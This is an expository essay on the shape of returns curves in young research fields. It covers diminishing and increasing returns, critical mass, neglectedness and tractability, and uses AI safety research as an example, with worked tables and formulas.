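# S-shaped returns, critical mass and increasing returns in young research fields

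## What a returns curve is and why its shape matters

A research field's returns curve is the relation between the total effort people have put into the field and the total value it has produced. Its shape matters to scientists choosing what to work on, and to the funders who pay them, because it affects how much one more researcher adds. Suppose one field has 50 researchers and another has 1,000, and their problems are equally important. The next researcher may add more in the small field, because 50 people have presumably left many easy problems unsolved. But if the small field lacks instruments, textbooks, teachers and any agreement on what its problems are, the next researcher may achieve very little there.

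The marginal return, which is the slope of the curve, is the value that one more unit of effort adds. The average return is total value divided by total effort. Returns diminish where each further unit adds less than the one before (a concave curve), and they increase where each further unit adds more (a convex curve). On an S-shaped curve, returns increase up to the inflection point, where the marginal return is highest, and diminish after it.

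The table gives invented figures for two fields. In field A, returns diminish from the first unit of effort, while field B has an S-shaped curve.

| Units of effort | A: total | A: marginal | A: average | B: total | B: marginal | B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 63 | 13 | 21 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 72 | 9 | 18 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
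| 5 | 80 | 8 | 16 | 75 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 84 | 4 | 14 | 78 | 3 | 13 |

Field B's inflection point comes at the fourth unit. A donor who judges B by its average return so far will undervalue it while it is young, because the average after two units is 5 and the third unit adds 20. The donor will overvalue it later, because the average after five units is 15 and the sixth adds 3.

Suppose a funder has six units to spend on the two fields, both untouched, and gives each unit to the field where it will add more. The first unit in B adds only 2, while even the sixth unit in A adds 4, so everything goes to A and the total is 84. Two units in A and four in B would have produced 110. The rule cannot go wrong in this way if both curves are concave. Here it fails once the budget reaches five units, which is enough to get past B's low early returns and still leave something for A.

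One reason a field might start so badly is that people must do setup work before it produces anything of value. *A cause can be too neglected*, an essay for effective altruists (people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good), gives several examples. Newcomers have to build knowledge from scratch, they staff their first organisation entirely with beginners, and they ask for support from people who have never heard of the problem.

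*A Theory of the Critical Mass*, by the sociologists Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), describes the S-shaped curve as the one economists usually assume. The paper focuses on the two halves of the curve, which it illustrates with telephone calls to city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives a 0.4 chance of a repair, the second raises it to 0.7, the third to 0.8, and by the sixth it reaches 0.9. In a poor area with little political clout, the first 20 calls bring the chance to only 0.01 and another 20 bring it to 0.1, but the next 20 worry city officials and bring it to 0.9. On average, a call in that last batch raises the chance of a repair 80 times as much as a call in the first.

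Oliver and colleagues treated concave and convex curves as versions of the S-shaped curve. A concave curve is an S with no slow start, and a convex curve is an S whose slow start is so long that nobody has the resources to reach the point of satiation. So two people can agree that returns are S-shaped but disagree about practical questions if one puts the inflection point at 10 researchers and the other at 2,000.

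### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual case for small fields rests on a framework for comparing global problems. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, credit it to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The framework has three factors. Importance is the value of solving the problem, or of making some progress on it. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes to the problem. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed measuring neglectedness as 1/W, where W is the amount of work being done.

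80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit organisation that gives career advice, defines the factors so that they multiply (it calls the first two scale and solvability):

value per extra person = (value per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort per extra person)

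Adding one researcher grows a field of 50 by 2% and a field of 1,000 by 0.1%. Neglectedness alone therefore favors the small field by a factor of 20.

Whether that factor holds depends on tractability, the middle term, because it is the only one that depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the two fields sit at different points on the same curve. If progress grows with the logarithm of effort, each doubling of effort achieves the same amount, so tractability is the same at every size and the newcomer to the small field adds 20 times as much. If progress grows with the square root of effort, returns diminish more slowly and the advantage shrinks to about 4.5. If progress is proportional to effort, tractability rises in step with the size of the field and cancels neglectedness, so it makes no difference which field the newcomer joins. If progress grows with the square of effort, the newcomer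 to the large field adds 20 times as much. MacAskill and colleagues make the general point that, intuitively, a high value of 1/W favours more work only if returns diminish.

None of this refutes the framework, since its three terms multiply to value per person whatever the shape of the curve. A reader of *A cause can be too neglected* raised this defence. The essay's author accepted it, but replied that people use the framework because it is easy to apply by intuition, which is no longer true when returns are increasing. (For a brand-new problem the framework breaks down, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms.) That reply seems right. The danger is that someone sees how few people work on a problem, assumes an ordinary figure for tractability, and never asks whether a field that small can get anything done.

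MacAskill and colleagues suggest a different split that avoids the trap. They measure how easy the problem is overall by dividing the value of a full solution by the total effort it would take. They then compare progress per unit of effort at the current margin with that average, and call the ratio leverage. An empty field can have high or very low leverage. If six units of effort solve the whole problem in the table, field B yields 13 per unit overall, so its leverage is about 0.15 at the first unit and 2.3 at the fourth. Field A's leverage is about 2.1 at the first unit and falls from there.

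People disagree about how often the difference arises in practice. 80,000 Hours holds that diminishing returns are the norm across whole problems, because people take the best opportunities first, and that increasing returns are more likely inside a single organisation. It says increasing returns might also occur across a problem at very small scales, but is unsure, because the first people to look at a problem also find out whether it is worth more work. People who make such estimates are nevertheless familiar with the possibility. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an August 2025 guide to back-of-the-envelope calculations with the three factors, collects links on cases where returns do not follow the standard, roughly logarithmic curve.

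### What "critical mass" can mean

People who suspect that a small field is stuck on the early, low-return part of the curve often say that it lacks critical mass. The phrase comes from nuclear physics, and according to *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), it had long been used in research without a proper definition. It has at least three meanings.

Critical mass can mean a minimum size for a research group (the people at one university who work on one subject). Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, defined it as the size below which a group is vulnerable to extinction, and estimated it at about 6 people in applied mathematics and 13 in physics. In their model, colleagues strengthen one another's work until the group is too large for them all to talk to one another, and the critical mass is half that saturation size. Above the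 critical mass, a recruit adds more to the group than they would to a large, saturated one. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), who extended this work in *Academic research groups*, reject the popular idea that quality jumps once a group passes the threshold, and point out that some small groups do as well as large ones or better.

Critical mass can also mean a minimum size for a whole field, wherever its members work. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) traced co-authorship in nine fields to find when scattered clusters of co-authors joined into one network containing most of the field. This happened at 18 authors in research on H5N1 influenza, at 228 in the study of cosmic strings (a topic in theoretical physics) and at 6,285 in sustainability science. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and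 specificity* (2018) reports the same pattern across many more fields, using over 189,000 articles, so it looks robust. Bettencourt and Kaiser interpret the joined network as a sign that researchers have come to share questions, concepts and methods. These sizes may not be minimums, though, because a field might do valuable work before its network joins up. They also vary too widely to give a funder a number to apply to a new field.

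The remaining sense of "critical mass" is a tipping point in how many people join. The economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter popularised such models in the 1970s. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes them as models in which each person makes a yes-or-no choice, people differ in their preferences, and an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Attendance at faculty seminars was one of Schelling's examples.

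Suppose that ten researchers would each enter a new field once a certain number of others had entered, and that the numbers they require are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The one who requires nobody enters, the one who requires a single colleague follows, and before long all ten are in. Now let the researcher who required one colleague require two. The pioneer enters and stays alone, although nine of the ten people are exactly as they were. (Oliver and colleagues use "critical mass" for something else again, the few people who contribute heavily while most do little. Where returns increase, those few pay the start-up costs and others then join them.)

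A field can have critical mass in one of these senses but not in another. Forty researchers in four groups of ten meet Kenna and Berche's minimum for applied mathematics, but they fall short of the joining-up size in eight of Bettencourt and Kaiser's nine fields. Neither fact shows whether another researcher will join. A tipping point concerns only how many people join, so a field can pass one, attract many researchers and still produce little of value.

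### Papers and value

Much of the evidence on growing fields is about papers, which are easy to count. Bettencourt and Kaiser report that the total number of papers in a field grows, on average, as a power of the total number of authors, called the scaling exponent. If the exponent is 1, doubling the number of authors doubles the number of papers. An exponent above 1 means increasing returns, measured in papers. For example, with an exponent of 1.2, twice as many authors produce about 2.3 times as many papers, or 15% more papers per author.

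The value of the research may not follow the same pattern. The additional papers may repeat one another or split one finding into several pieces, while an early paper that gave the field its method counts as only one. Bettencourt and Kaiser's data contain about 3.2 papers per author for carbon nanotubes and 0.76 for scrapie and prions, the subject in which biologists learned that a misfolded protein can transmit disease. This fourfold difference in papers per author doesn't mean that a nanotube researcher's work is four times as valuable.

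Expert judgement gets closer. Kenna and Berche used the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels graded the work of each group. They weighted the grades as the English funding formula did, counting world-leading research seven times as much as internationally recognised research, and internationally excellent research three times as much. This measures quality as other scientists see it. But a donor who funds a field to prevent a disease wants to know how much nearer prevention is, and a run of excellent papers may not bring it any nearer. Judging a field by its papers can also understate progress, because training students or assembling a dataset may yield few papers for years and still raise the value of later work.

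### AI safety and four views of the curve

These questions have practical consequences for AI safety research, a young field that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, particularly as they become more capable. Some of its researchers work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Others study what goes on inside a neural network when it produces an answer (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities, or design safeguards meant to hold even if a model misbehaves. The field also includes non-technical work on laws, standards and the conduct of AI companies. It had roughly a thousand full-time workers in 2025. How strongly that small number supports an argument from neglectedness depends on the shape of the field's returns curve and where the field sits on it.

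There are four main views of how returns change as a young field grows. The first is that returns diminish from the start, because researchers pick the most promising problems first and leave harder or less useful ones to those who come later. The second is that returns rise before they fall, because early researchers spend much of their effort on tools, concepts and training that become useful only when more people arrive. The third is that a new field is a coordination problem, in which entering is worthwhile for each person only if enough others enter too, so a promising field can stay empty. The fourth is that even a small field can have too many people in the wrong places, if newcomers all take up the same few research agendas and duplicate one another's work.

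## The view that returns diminish from the start

*Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009) gives an extreme example from anatomy of a field running out of problems. The search for the major internal organs of the human body began in ancient times and ended in 1880, when Ivar Sandström discovered the human parathyroid gland. Few fields run out so completely, but their remaining problems may get steadily harder.

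The belief that returns diminish affects what people choose to study. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Economics Research Agenda* (2024) favours largely unexplored topics, citing diminishing returns to research.

### Why each doubling might achieve the same

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the 1/W measure of neglectedness, also made the main theoretical argument for this view. In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt defended a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of total effort in an area with many different problems tends to add about the same value, at least over a reasonable range.

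To see why, suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 unit of effort each, ten that take about 10, ten that take about 100 and ten that take about 1,000. All are equally valuable, and people solve the easiest first. The first ten problems take about 10 units altogether, the next ten take 100, the next ten 1,000 and the last ten 10,000. Each batch adds as much value as the one before but takes ten times the effort.

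The argument assumes that the difficulties of problems are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that the value of solving a problem is unrelated to its difficulty. If harder problems were usually worth more, later batches would add more value, and if value rose in proportion to difficulty, returns would not diminish at all. Cotton-Barratt finds the second assumption reasonable for many areas, since the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the biggest benefits and sometimes don't. He also sets aside fields in which one discovery is worth far more than any other, because their returns would come in a single jump.

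Researchers who knew everything about a field's problems would start with the ones that had the highest ratio of benefit to cost, while researchers who knew nothing about them might work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt argues that both approaches give roughly logarithmic returns in the middle of a field's life, so researchers with partial knowledge should get roughly logarithmic returns too.

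He tested this on an invented field of 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes 1 unit of effort and each one after that takes 5% more than the last, so the hardest takes 125. The table shows how many problems people would solve if they started with the easiest.

| Total effort | Problems solved | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | – |
| 50 | 25 | 9 |
| 100 | 36 | 11 |
| 200 | 49 | 13 |
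| 400 | 62 | 13 |
| 800 | 76 | 14 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 14 |

The law works well from 100 units onwards. The early doublings add less than the later ones because the easiest problems are similarly difficult, so returns are at first nearly proportional to effort. Even during those early doublings, the marginal return never rises, because each problem takes more effort than the last.

In Cotton-Barratt's own figures, people work on all the problems in parallel, dividing their effort equally. They have solved 16 problems after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. On a logarithmic curve, the marginal return after 1,000 units would be a fifth of what it was after 200, but here it is about a quarter. It should then halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units, but it falls by a factor of only about 1.4. With 200 problems spaced in the same way, so that they cover more orders of magnitude,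 it falls by a factor of 1.9.

The discrepancy arises because the field is running out of problems, so each remaining problem gets a larger share of the effort. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this is an artefact of the model, since in most real fields the number of open questions grows as people work. That growth also casts doubt on the law, because the model starts with a complete list of problems whose difficulties never change. If solving one problem makes others easier, or reveals easy ones that nobody had thought of, later researchers may find plenty of easy problems too.

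Researchers have measured something close to the parallel case in machine learning, where a language model can attempt each of many problems repeatedly. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but success across the whole set improves much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens exactly when the set contains enough problems on which the model almost never succeeds. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that halving the share of unsolved problems requires multiplying the number of attempts by a constant, which is larger when very hard problems are more common. This is good evidence that a spread of difficulties can produce diminishing returns by itself. However, the model's earlier attempts don't make later ones easier, as they would for researchers who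 build on one another's results.

Returns can also diminish at other speeds. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that funders take the best opportunities first and that the supply of opportunities follows a power law, with many poor ones and few excellent ones. The marginal return is then proportional to 1/E^η, where E is total spending and η (eta) depends on how quickly opportunities get worse. If η is 1, returns are logarithmic, and doubling the spending halves the marginal return. According to the essay, Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, treats the returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic by default. For GiveWell, Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375, at which doubling the spending lowers the marginal return by only 23%.

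### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

Some problems produce no value until somebody solves them completely. Half a fusion reactor, for example, produces no electricity. If the whole problem takes D units of effort, its returns curve is a step that stays at zero until effort reaches D and then jumps to the full value. This looks like the opposite of diminishing returns, since every unit before the last one adds nothing.

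Cotton-Barratt argued in an earlier essay that the step matters less than it seems, because people choosing what to fund rarely know D even to within a factor of ten. They have to average over the values it might take, and the average is a smooth curve. Suppose that D lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000 units and that its distribution is log-uniform, which means that D is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or between 400 and 800. There are almost exactly ten doublings between 1 and 1,000, so each adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. In general, if D lies between x and y, then

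chance of success by z units = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The marginal return is 1/(z × ln(y/x)), which is inversely proportional to the effort already spent, z. In the example, the 11th unit adds about 1.4 percentage points and the 101st adds about 0.14. Expected returns therefore diminish from the start of the range, even though the true curve is a step.

The estimate changes as people work. If 50 units bring no solution, D must be above 50, and the next unit has a 0.7% chance of success, compared with the 0.3% estimated for that same unit before work began. Past about 370 units without success, the chance per unit starts to rise in this model, but only because D is assumed to be no more than 1,000. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, and there the chance per unit keeps falling as failures accumulate.

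The problem may also be impossible. In a discussion of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt suggested multiplying the estimated chance of success by the probability that a solution exists. If that probability is one half, each doubling adds 5 percentage points instead of 10, and the shape of the curve stays the same. Failure also makes it less likely that a solution exists, and after 100 units without success the probability has dropped from one half to a quarter.

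Smoothing also protects donors from overrating their own contribution. finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, warns against relying on a single best guess of D. Suppose other people will spend 90 units and a donor can add 10. If the donor's best guess is that D is 95, the gift seems to turn failure into success. If D instead follows the log-uniform distribution above, from 1 to 1,000, the gift raises the chance of success by 1.5 percentage points.

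The smooth curve describes what a funder should expect on average. A funder who backs a single all-or-nothing problem will still see it either solved or unsolved, but one who backs a hundred, with difficulties spread in this way, can expect the actual results to follow the curve fairly closely.

### Shulman's reasons and the dispute over levels

In an online exchange with a critic who doubted that neglected causes deserve any preference, the researcher Carl Shulman claimed that returns diminish on average across the causes that effective altruists support. He started from Cotton-Barratt's argument about difficulty and added that returns to research and development diminish systematically across many fields. He believed that studies of lobbying and campaign finance support the same conclusion, and that donors' experience with neglected causes has so far been good.

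Shulman also argued from the limits on how much good anyone can do. A donor may occasionally find a way to save a life for $100, but a trillion dollars spent at that rate would save ten billion people, which is more than the world contains. Nor can anyone reduce the probability of human extinction below zero. These limits imply that very good opportunities must run out at some scale, but not that returns diminish from the start. Shulman acknowledged that returns might increase before they diminish.

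The critic replied that the political research Shulman cited compares different issues. Even if lobbying works better on issues that get little public attention, the second dollar spent on one issue may not achieve less than the first. Shulman had also mentioned that new movements compound, since recruits bring in further recruits. The critic pointed out that this makes early recruits valuable but doesn't show whether returns increase or diminish. Returns to recruitment increase only if each new member takes fewer resources to win over than the last.

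Their most important disagreement was over how to measure research output. Shulman's evidence came from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose best-known example is the computer chip. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites their finding that doubling a processor's power takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The critic objected that a doubling now adds far more transistors. By the critic's estimate, chips hold about a million times as many transistors as they did then, so each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many per year. Research productivity has therefore fallen sharply in percentage terms but risen sharply in levels (the number of transistors added). The critic thought altruists should care about levels, because a health programme's value depends on how many lives it saves and not on the percentage by which it raises a total.

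This is a good objection to the chip example. It also weakens the broader finding in *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) that research productivity halves every 13 years, because that finding also concerns the effort needed for steady percentage growth. However, a count of transistors is a poor measure of value. If people benefit about equally from each doubling of computing power, percentage growth is a better measure.

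Other evidence for diminishing returns already measures output in levels. J.W. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It has risen modestly since, but partly because companies have turned to drugs for rare diseases, which have fewer eligible patients. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* finds that the numbers of known chemical elements and mammal species have risen roughly linearly over time, while scientific effort has grown much faster. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) similarly concludes that knowledge in general grows linearly, while publications grow much faster. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed a law that predicts this pattern. According to the Internet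 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, the law holds that knowledge is the logarithm of the available information, so when information grows exponentially, knowledge grows only linearly.

Together, these counts are a fairly good answer to the critic for mature fields. They are little evidence about young ones, because drug research was already a substantial industry in 1950 and the figures for science as a whole mix fields of every age. In *Pushing the complexity barrier*, Gros (2012) studied life expectancy and weather forecasting and concluded that results grow far more slowly than funding, but qualified the claim of diminishing returns with "at least in established fields".

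### Where the argument can fail

Cotton-Barratt wrote that the logarithmic approximation can break down, particularly towards the beginning or end of a field. It has to break down at the very beginning, because a logarithmic curve has no finite value at zero effort. A commenter on the Pareto essay pointed out that if η is 1 or more and nobody has done anything yet, the first thing anyone does has infinite value.

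Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, looked at early phases separately when comparing the number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors. Rescher's logarithmic law fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, quadrupling the number of people doubles the number of first-rate contributors, so returns still diminish, but more slowly. When Wagner-Döbler instead counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, returns were constant or increasing. This partly supports the view that returns diminish from the start, provided that one values first-rate work rather than the number of results.

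The more serious failure occurs when people know that a problem has a minimum cost. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 essay, relies on logarithmic returns. A commenter on the essay described them as "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for people who know nothing about how a problem is structured. The commenter's counterexample was the COVID-19 vaccine, on which nobody had spent anything when the disease emerged. Going from $1 million to $2 million would not have helped much, because neither amount could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a lot.

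Suppose people learn that the problem in the earlier example will take at least 50 units. They might have ruled out every value of D below 50, leaving D log-uniform between 50 and 1,000. Or, as in the kind of case Cotton-Barratt gives, they might have discovered that the work includes 50 units of routine effort on top of a part whose difficulty is still unknown, between 1 and 1,000 units. The table compares the chance of success in each case with the chance in the original example.

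| Total effort | D from 1 to 1,000 | D from 50 to 1,000 | 50 routine units plus 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 59% | 6% | 33% |
| 100 | 67% | 23% | 57% |
| 200 | 77% | 46% | 73% |
| 400 | 87% | 69% | 85% |

In both new cases the first 50 units achieve nothing by themselves. Uncertainty no longer removes the threshold, and returns diminish only after it. In the case where D is between 50 and 1,000, the average return is highest at about 136 units, so a donor who can pay for only 25 would do better to give elsewhere unless other people will supply the rest. In the case with 50 routine units, the first ten units after the threshold are worth more than the next 40.

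But people sometimes believe in minimums that don't exist. Medical researchers often treat a study as worthless if it has fewer participants than the standard calculation requires. *Current sample size conventions* calls this a myth and argues that a study's value has diminishing returns to its size, so a study with half the participants keeps more than half its projected value. A claim that a field needs 50 researchers before it can achieve anything deserves the same suspicion, unless someone can explain what 49 couldn't do.

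Even a real minimum matters less if the field is going to pass it anyway. If other people will bring the total to 200 units whatever a donor does, one more unit today raises the final total to 201. With D between 50 and 1,000, that adds about 0.17 percentage points, even if today's total is only 10. The COVID commenter made the related point that early work can be valuable because it prompts later spending. Neither point applies when no later spending is expected. Another commenter on the same essay had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and rejected it because they found no organisation working on the problem that could take the money.

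## The view that returns rise before they fall

A problem may be worth pursuing even if no organisation working on it can use a donor's money. In the interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed war between great powers. People he spoke to usually asked what anyone could do about it and lost interest because nobody had much of an answer. MacAskill took their reaction as evidence that returns follow an S-curve. If nobody had ever invested in AI or discussed it, he said, people who suddenly decided that it mattered wouldn't know what to do either. Early effort goes into finding out where people can contribute, which makes later effort more productive.

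MacAskill thought he might be just as worried about war or genetic enhancement as about AI. But effective altruists had already built the infrastructure for working on AI, and AI was booming, so he thought they should keep concentrating on it. He also wanted research into other possible top causes, to help choose which one to concentrate on next.

Trained people and working organisations are a reason to continue because they make the next unit of effort more productive. Counting them is not the sunk-cost fallacy, which would be to continue because of money already spent. Such assets can also lose their value. In the same interview, MacAskill said that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the dangers of AI, became more or less obsolete in the year it appeared, because it had only four pages on deep learning just as that method took off.

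A lack of ideas is weak evidence for an S-curve, though. People would be just as short of ideas if wars between great powers were hard to prevent at any level of effort. Telling the two cases apart requires a reason to think that early work makes later work more productive.

### Where early effort goes

*A cause can be too neglected* gives setup costs as the reason. Its author had found several animal welfare problems that apparently nobody worked on, including the use of live fish as bait and the feeding of rodents to pet snakes, and at first saw the neglect purely as an advantage. The essay compares these problems with a familiar intervention, suicide hotlines. People who already run hotlines can teach others, donors can fund existing organisations, and outsiders understand what the money is for. Someone who wants to help bait fish first has to develop the expertise, set up an organisation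 and explain the problem to outsiders.

The size of the setup cost depends on how much newcomers can borrow from neighbouring fields. A commenter suggested that animal advocates could reuse their experience of campaigning against companies. The author replied that those campaigns need a company whose customers care about animals and a demand it can meet without going bankrupt, and that the bait and fish-stocking businesses met neither condition. Experience of lobbying legislators would carry over better.

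The author considered this only a minor argument against starting new causes, because the information gained by exploring one can outweigh the cost. To encourage people who explore, the author added that a cause may still be promising even if they see no way to make an immediate difference, since its potential depends on what people could achieve after paying the setup costs.

Another commenter quoted Oesterheld's guess, in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017), that the first $10,000 in most cause areas probably goes on setting priorities, organising, or interventions that later turn out to be poor choices. The commenter also quoted Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, on small charities. Someone running a charity alone has to do the marketing, the accounts and the programme itself, while a larger charity can hire a specialist for each and spread fixed costs, such as legal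 registration, over more work. Todd concluded that the fifth employee can easily add more than the fourth. This is good evidence about organisations, but a field could contain many efficient organisations and still be running out of good problems.

*Against neglectedness* describes a mechanism that applies to whole fields. People may need to do a great deal of groundwork to find out which problems are easy, or to make problems easy. The argument for diminishing returns depends on the first people in a field taking the best opportunities, which they can't do if nobody can recognise those opportunities yet.

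In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Donny Feng suggests that returns tend to diminish when an intervention's benefits are modular, additive and independent. Bed nets against malaria are an example, because one family's net does little to change the value of the next family's. Feng suggests that returns can increase when one person's adoption makes the thing more useful to others, when people must invest heavily before seeing any benefit, or when people improve with practice. Research results often build on one another, so it is less clear that returns diminish in a research field than with bed nets.

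Feng's main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that further investment makes earlier investment more valuable by lowering costs and paying for grid storage. The example shows that a field can attract huge sums and still have much left to do, but not that another dollar now achieves more than a dollar did ten years ago, which Feng asserts without an estimate.

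Returns may appear to increase in a newly funded field simply because it is short of researchers. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* proposed measuring a field's resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. On that formula, quadrupling the money while the number of researchers stays the same doubles what one more researcher adds, which makes the field more attractive to newcomers. But doubling both money and people only doubles the field's effective resources, so the formula has no increasing returns to scale.

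### When a little information is worth nothing

A formal argument from economics can support MacAskill's account of early learning. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) examines a theorem by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz that the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Free information never makes a decision-maker worse off, so unless the information is useless, its value has to rise at some later point. Returns therefore increase over some range.

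Suppose a funder must choose between two projects, exactly one of which will succeed, and gives the first a 70% chance. A preliminary study's accuracy is the probability that it identifies the right project. At 50% accuracy, the study is no better than a coin flip. From there up to 70%, the funder should back the first project whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing. Above 70%, the funder should follow the study, and each further percentage point of accuracy adds one percentage point to the chance of success. If every point of accuracy costs the same, the money spent on the first 20 points above 50% is a setup cost.

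Chade and Schlee note that Radner and Stiglitz gave examples in which the theorem's assumptions fail and returns diminish. The published version of Chade and Schlee's paper, *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, sets out conditions that produce increasing returns in a more general setting. The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does.

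In the example, a study with a 10% chance of revealing the right project for certain and a 90% chance of revealing nothing would immediately raise the funder's chance of success from 70% to 73%. The theorem therefore supports MacAskill's case only if early research mostly produces weak evidence. That seems plausible for a field whose members are still working out what to measure.

### Problems with several necessary parts

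*Against neglectedness* also discusses all-or-nothing problems, such as eliminating an infectious disease, which it calls "clustered value problems". It argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to these problems because, although people may do the easy parts first, someone has to do the hard parts too, and every unit of work contributes equally to the result. That is a fair way to share the credit after a success, but a donor deciding whether to contribute also needs to know whether enough work will ever be done to solve the problem.

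Uncertainty about the total cost can smooth such a problem into a curve of diminishing returns, as Cotton-Barratt argued, but only if there is a reasonable chance that the whole problem is easy. Suppose a solution has four necessary parts. Each takes somewhere between 1 and 1,000 units of effort, with a log-uniform distribution, and the difficulty of one part reveals nothing about the others. If people divide their effort equally, then

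chance of finishing all four with z units each = (ln z / ln 1,000)⁴

The first 40 units, ten for each part, give a 1.2% chance of success, and the next 40 add 2.3 percentage points. Returns increase until each part has received about 20 units, or 80 in total. With only one part, returns would diminish from the start, because one part may well be easy but all four rarely are. The effect is weaker if the parts tend to be similarly difficult, so that a problem with one easy part usually has four.

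### Three curves

A returns curve with a slow start can take several forms. Let x be the total effort and f(x) the share of the problem solved, from 0 to 1. The simplest is a pure threshold, the step-shaped curve of an all-or-nothing problem. A logistic curve has the formula

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where m is the effort at which half the problem is solved and k sets how steep the curve is. Its marginal return is k × f(x) × (1 − f(x)), which is highest at m. While f(x) is small, the marginal return grows almost exponentially, so a logistic curve suits a field in which each advance speeds up the next. A third option rises more gently:

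f(x) = x² / (x² + 100²)

At low levels of effort this is close to x²/10,000, so doubling the effort achieves about four times as much.

The table compares marginal returns on these curves with those on a logarithmic curve. The threshold and the logistic midpoint are both at 100 units, and k is 0.05. The logarithmic curve and the third curve have the same marginal return at 100 units.

| Total effort | Logarithmic | x²/(x² + 100²) | Logistic | Threshold |
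|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0064 | 0.0035 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 1 (the 100th unit) |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0 |

The third curve is convenient because its turning points are easy to find. Differentiating it gives

marginal return = 20,000x / (x² + 10,000)²

Differentiating again gives 20,000 × (10,000 − 3x²) / (x² + 10,000)³. This is zero when 3x² = 10,000, so the inflection point is at x = 100/√3, or about 58 units.

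The average return is f(x)/x = x/(x² + 10,000). Its derivative is (10,000 − x²)/(x² + 10,000)², which is zero at x = 100. The average is therefore highest at 100 units, where it equals 0.005. Between 58 and 100 units, the marginal return is falling but still above the average, so the average keeps rising.

### When the crowded cause is better

Suppose two equally important causes both follow the third curve, and one has received 10 units of effort and the other 50. On a logarithmic curve, an extra unit would do five times as much good in the neglected cause. On the third curve, the marginal return is about 0.0020 in the neglected cause and 0.0064 in the crowded one, so an extra unit does over three times as much good in the crowded cause. A donor who relied on the logarithmic rule would misjudge the ratio between them by a factor of 16.

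The reversal holds only up to a point. For a small donor, the cause with 10 units is worse than a larger one with up to about 180 units, but better than one with more. It is about 13 times better than a cause with 500 units. Neglectedness is therefore still a good guide when the alternative is far past its inflection point. It is a poor guide when both causes are young, or when the larger one has only recently become productive.

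These figures are for one extra unit. Suppose instead that a donor has 90 units and must give them all to one cause. In the neglected cause, they raise total effort from 10 to 100 and the share solved from 0.0099 to 0.5, a gain of 0.0054 per unit. In the crowded cause, they raise effort from 50 to 140 and the share solved from 0.2 to 0.662, a gain of 0.0051 per unit. The donor should now prefer the neglected cause, because the gift is large enough to carry it through the slow start and up the steep part of the curve. (Splitting the money to bring both causes to 75 units would do slightly better still, at 0.0057 per unit.)

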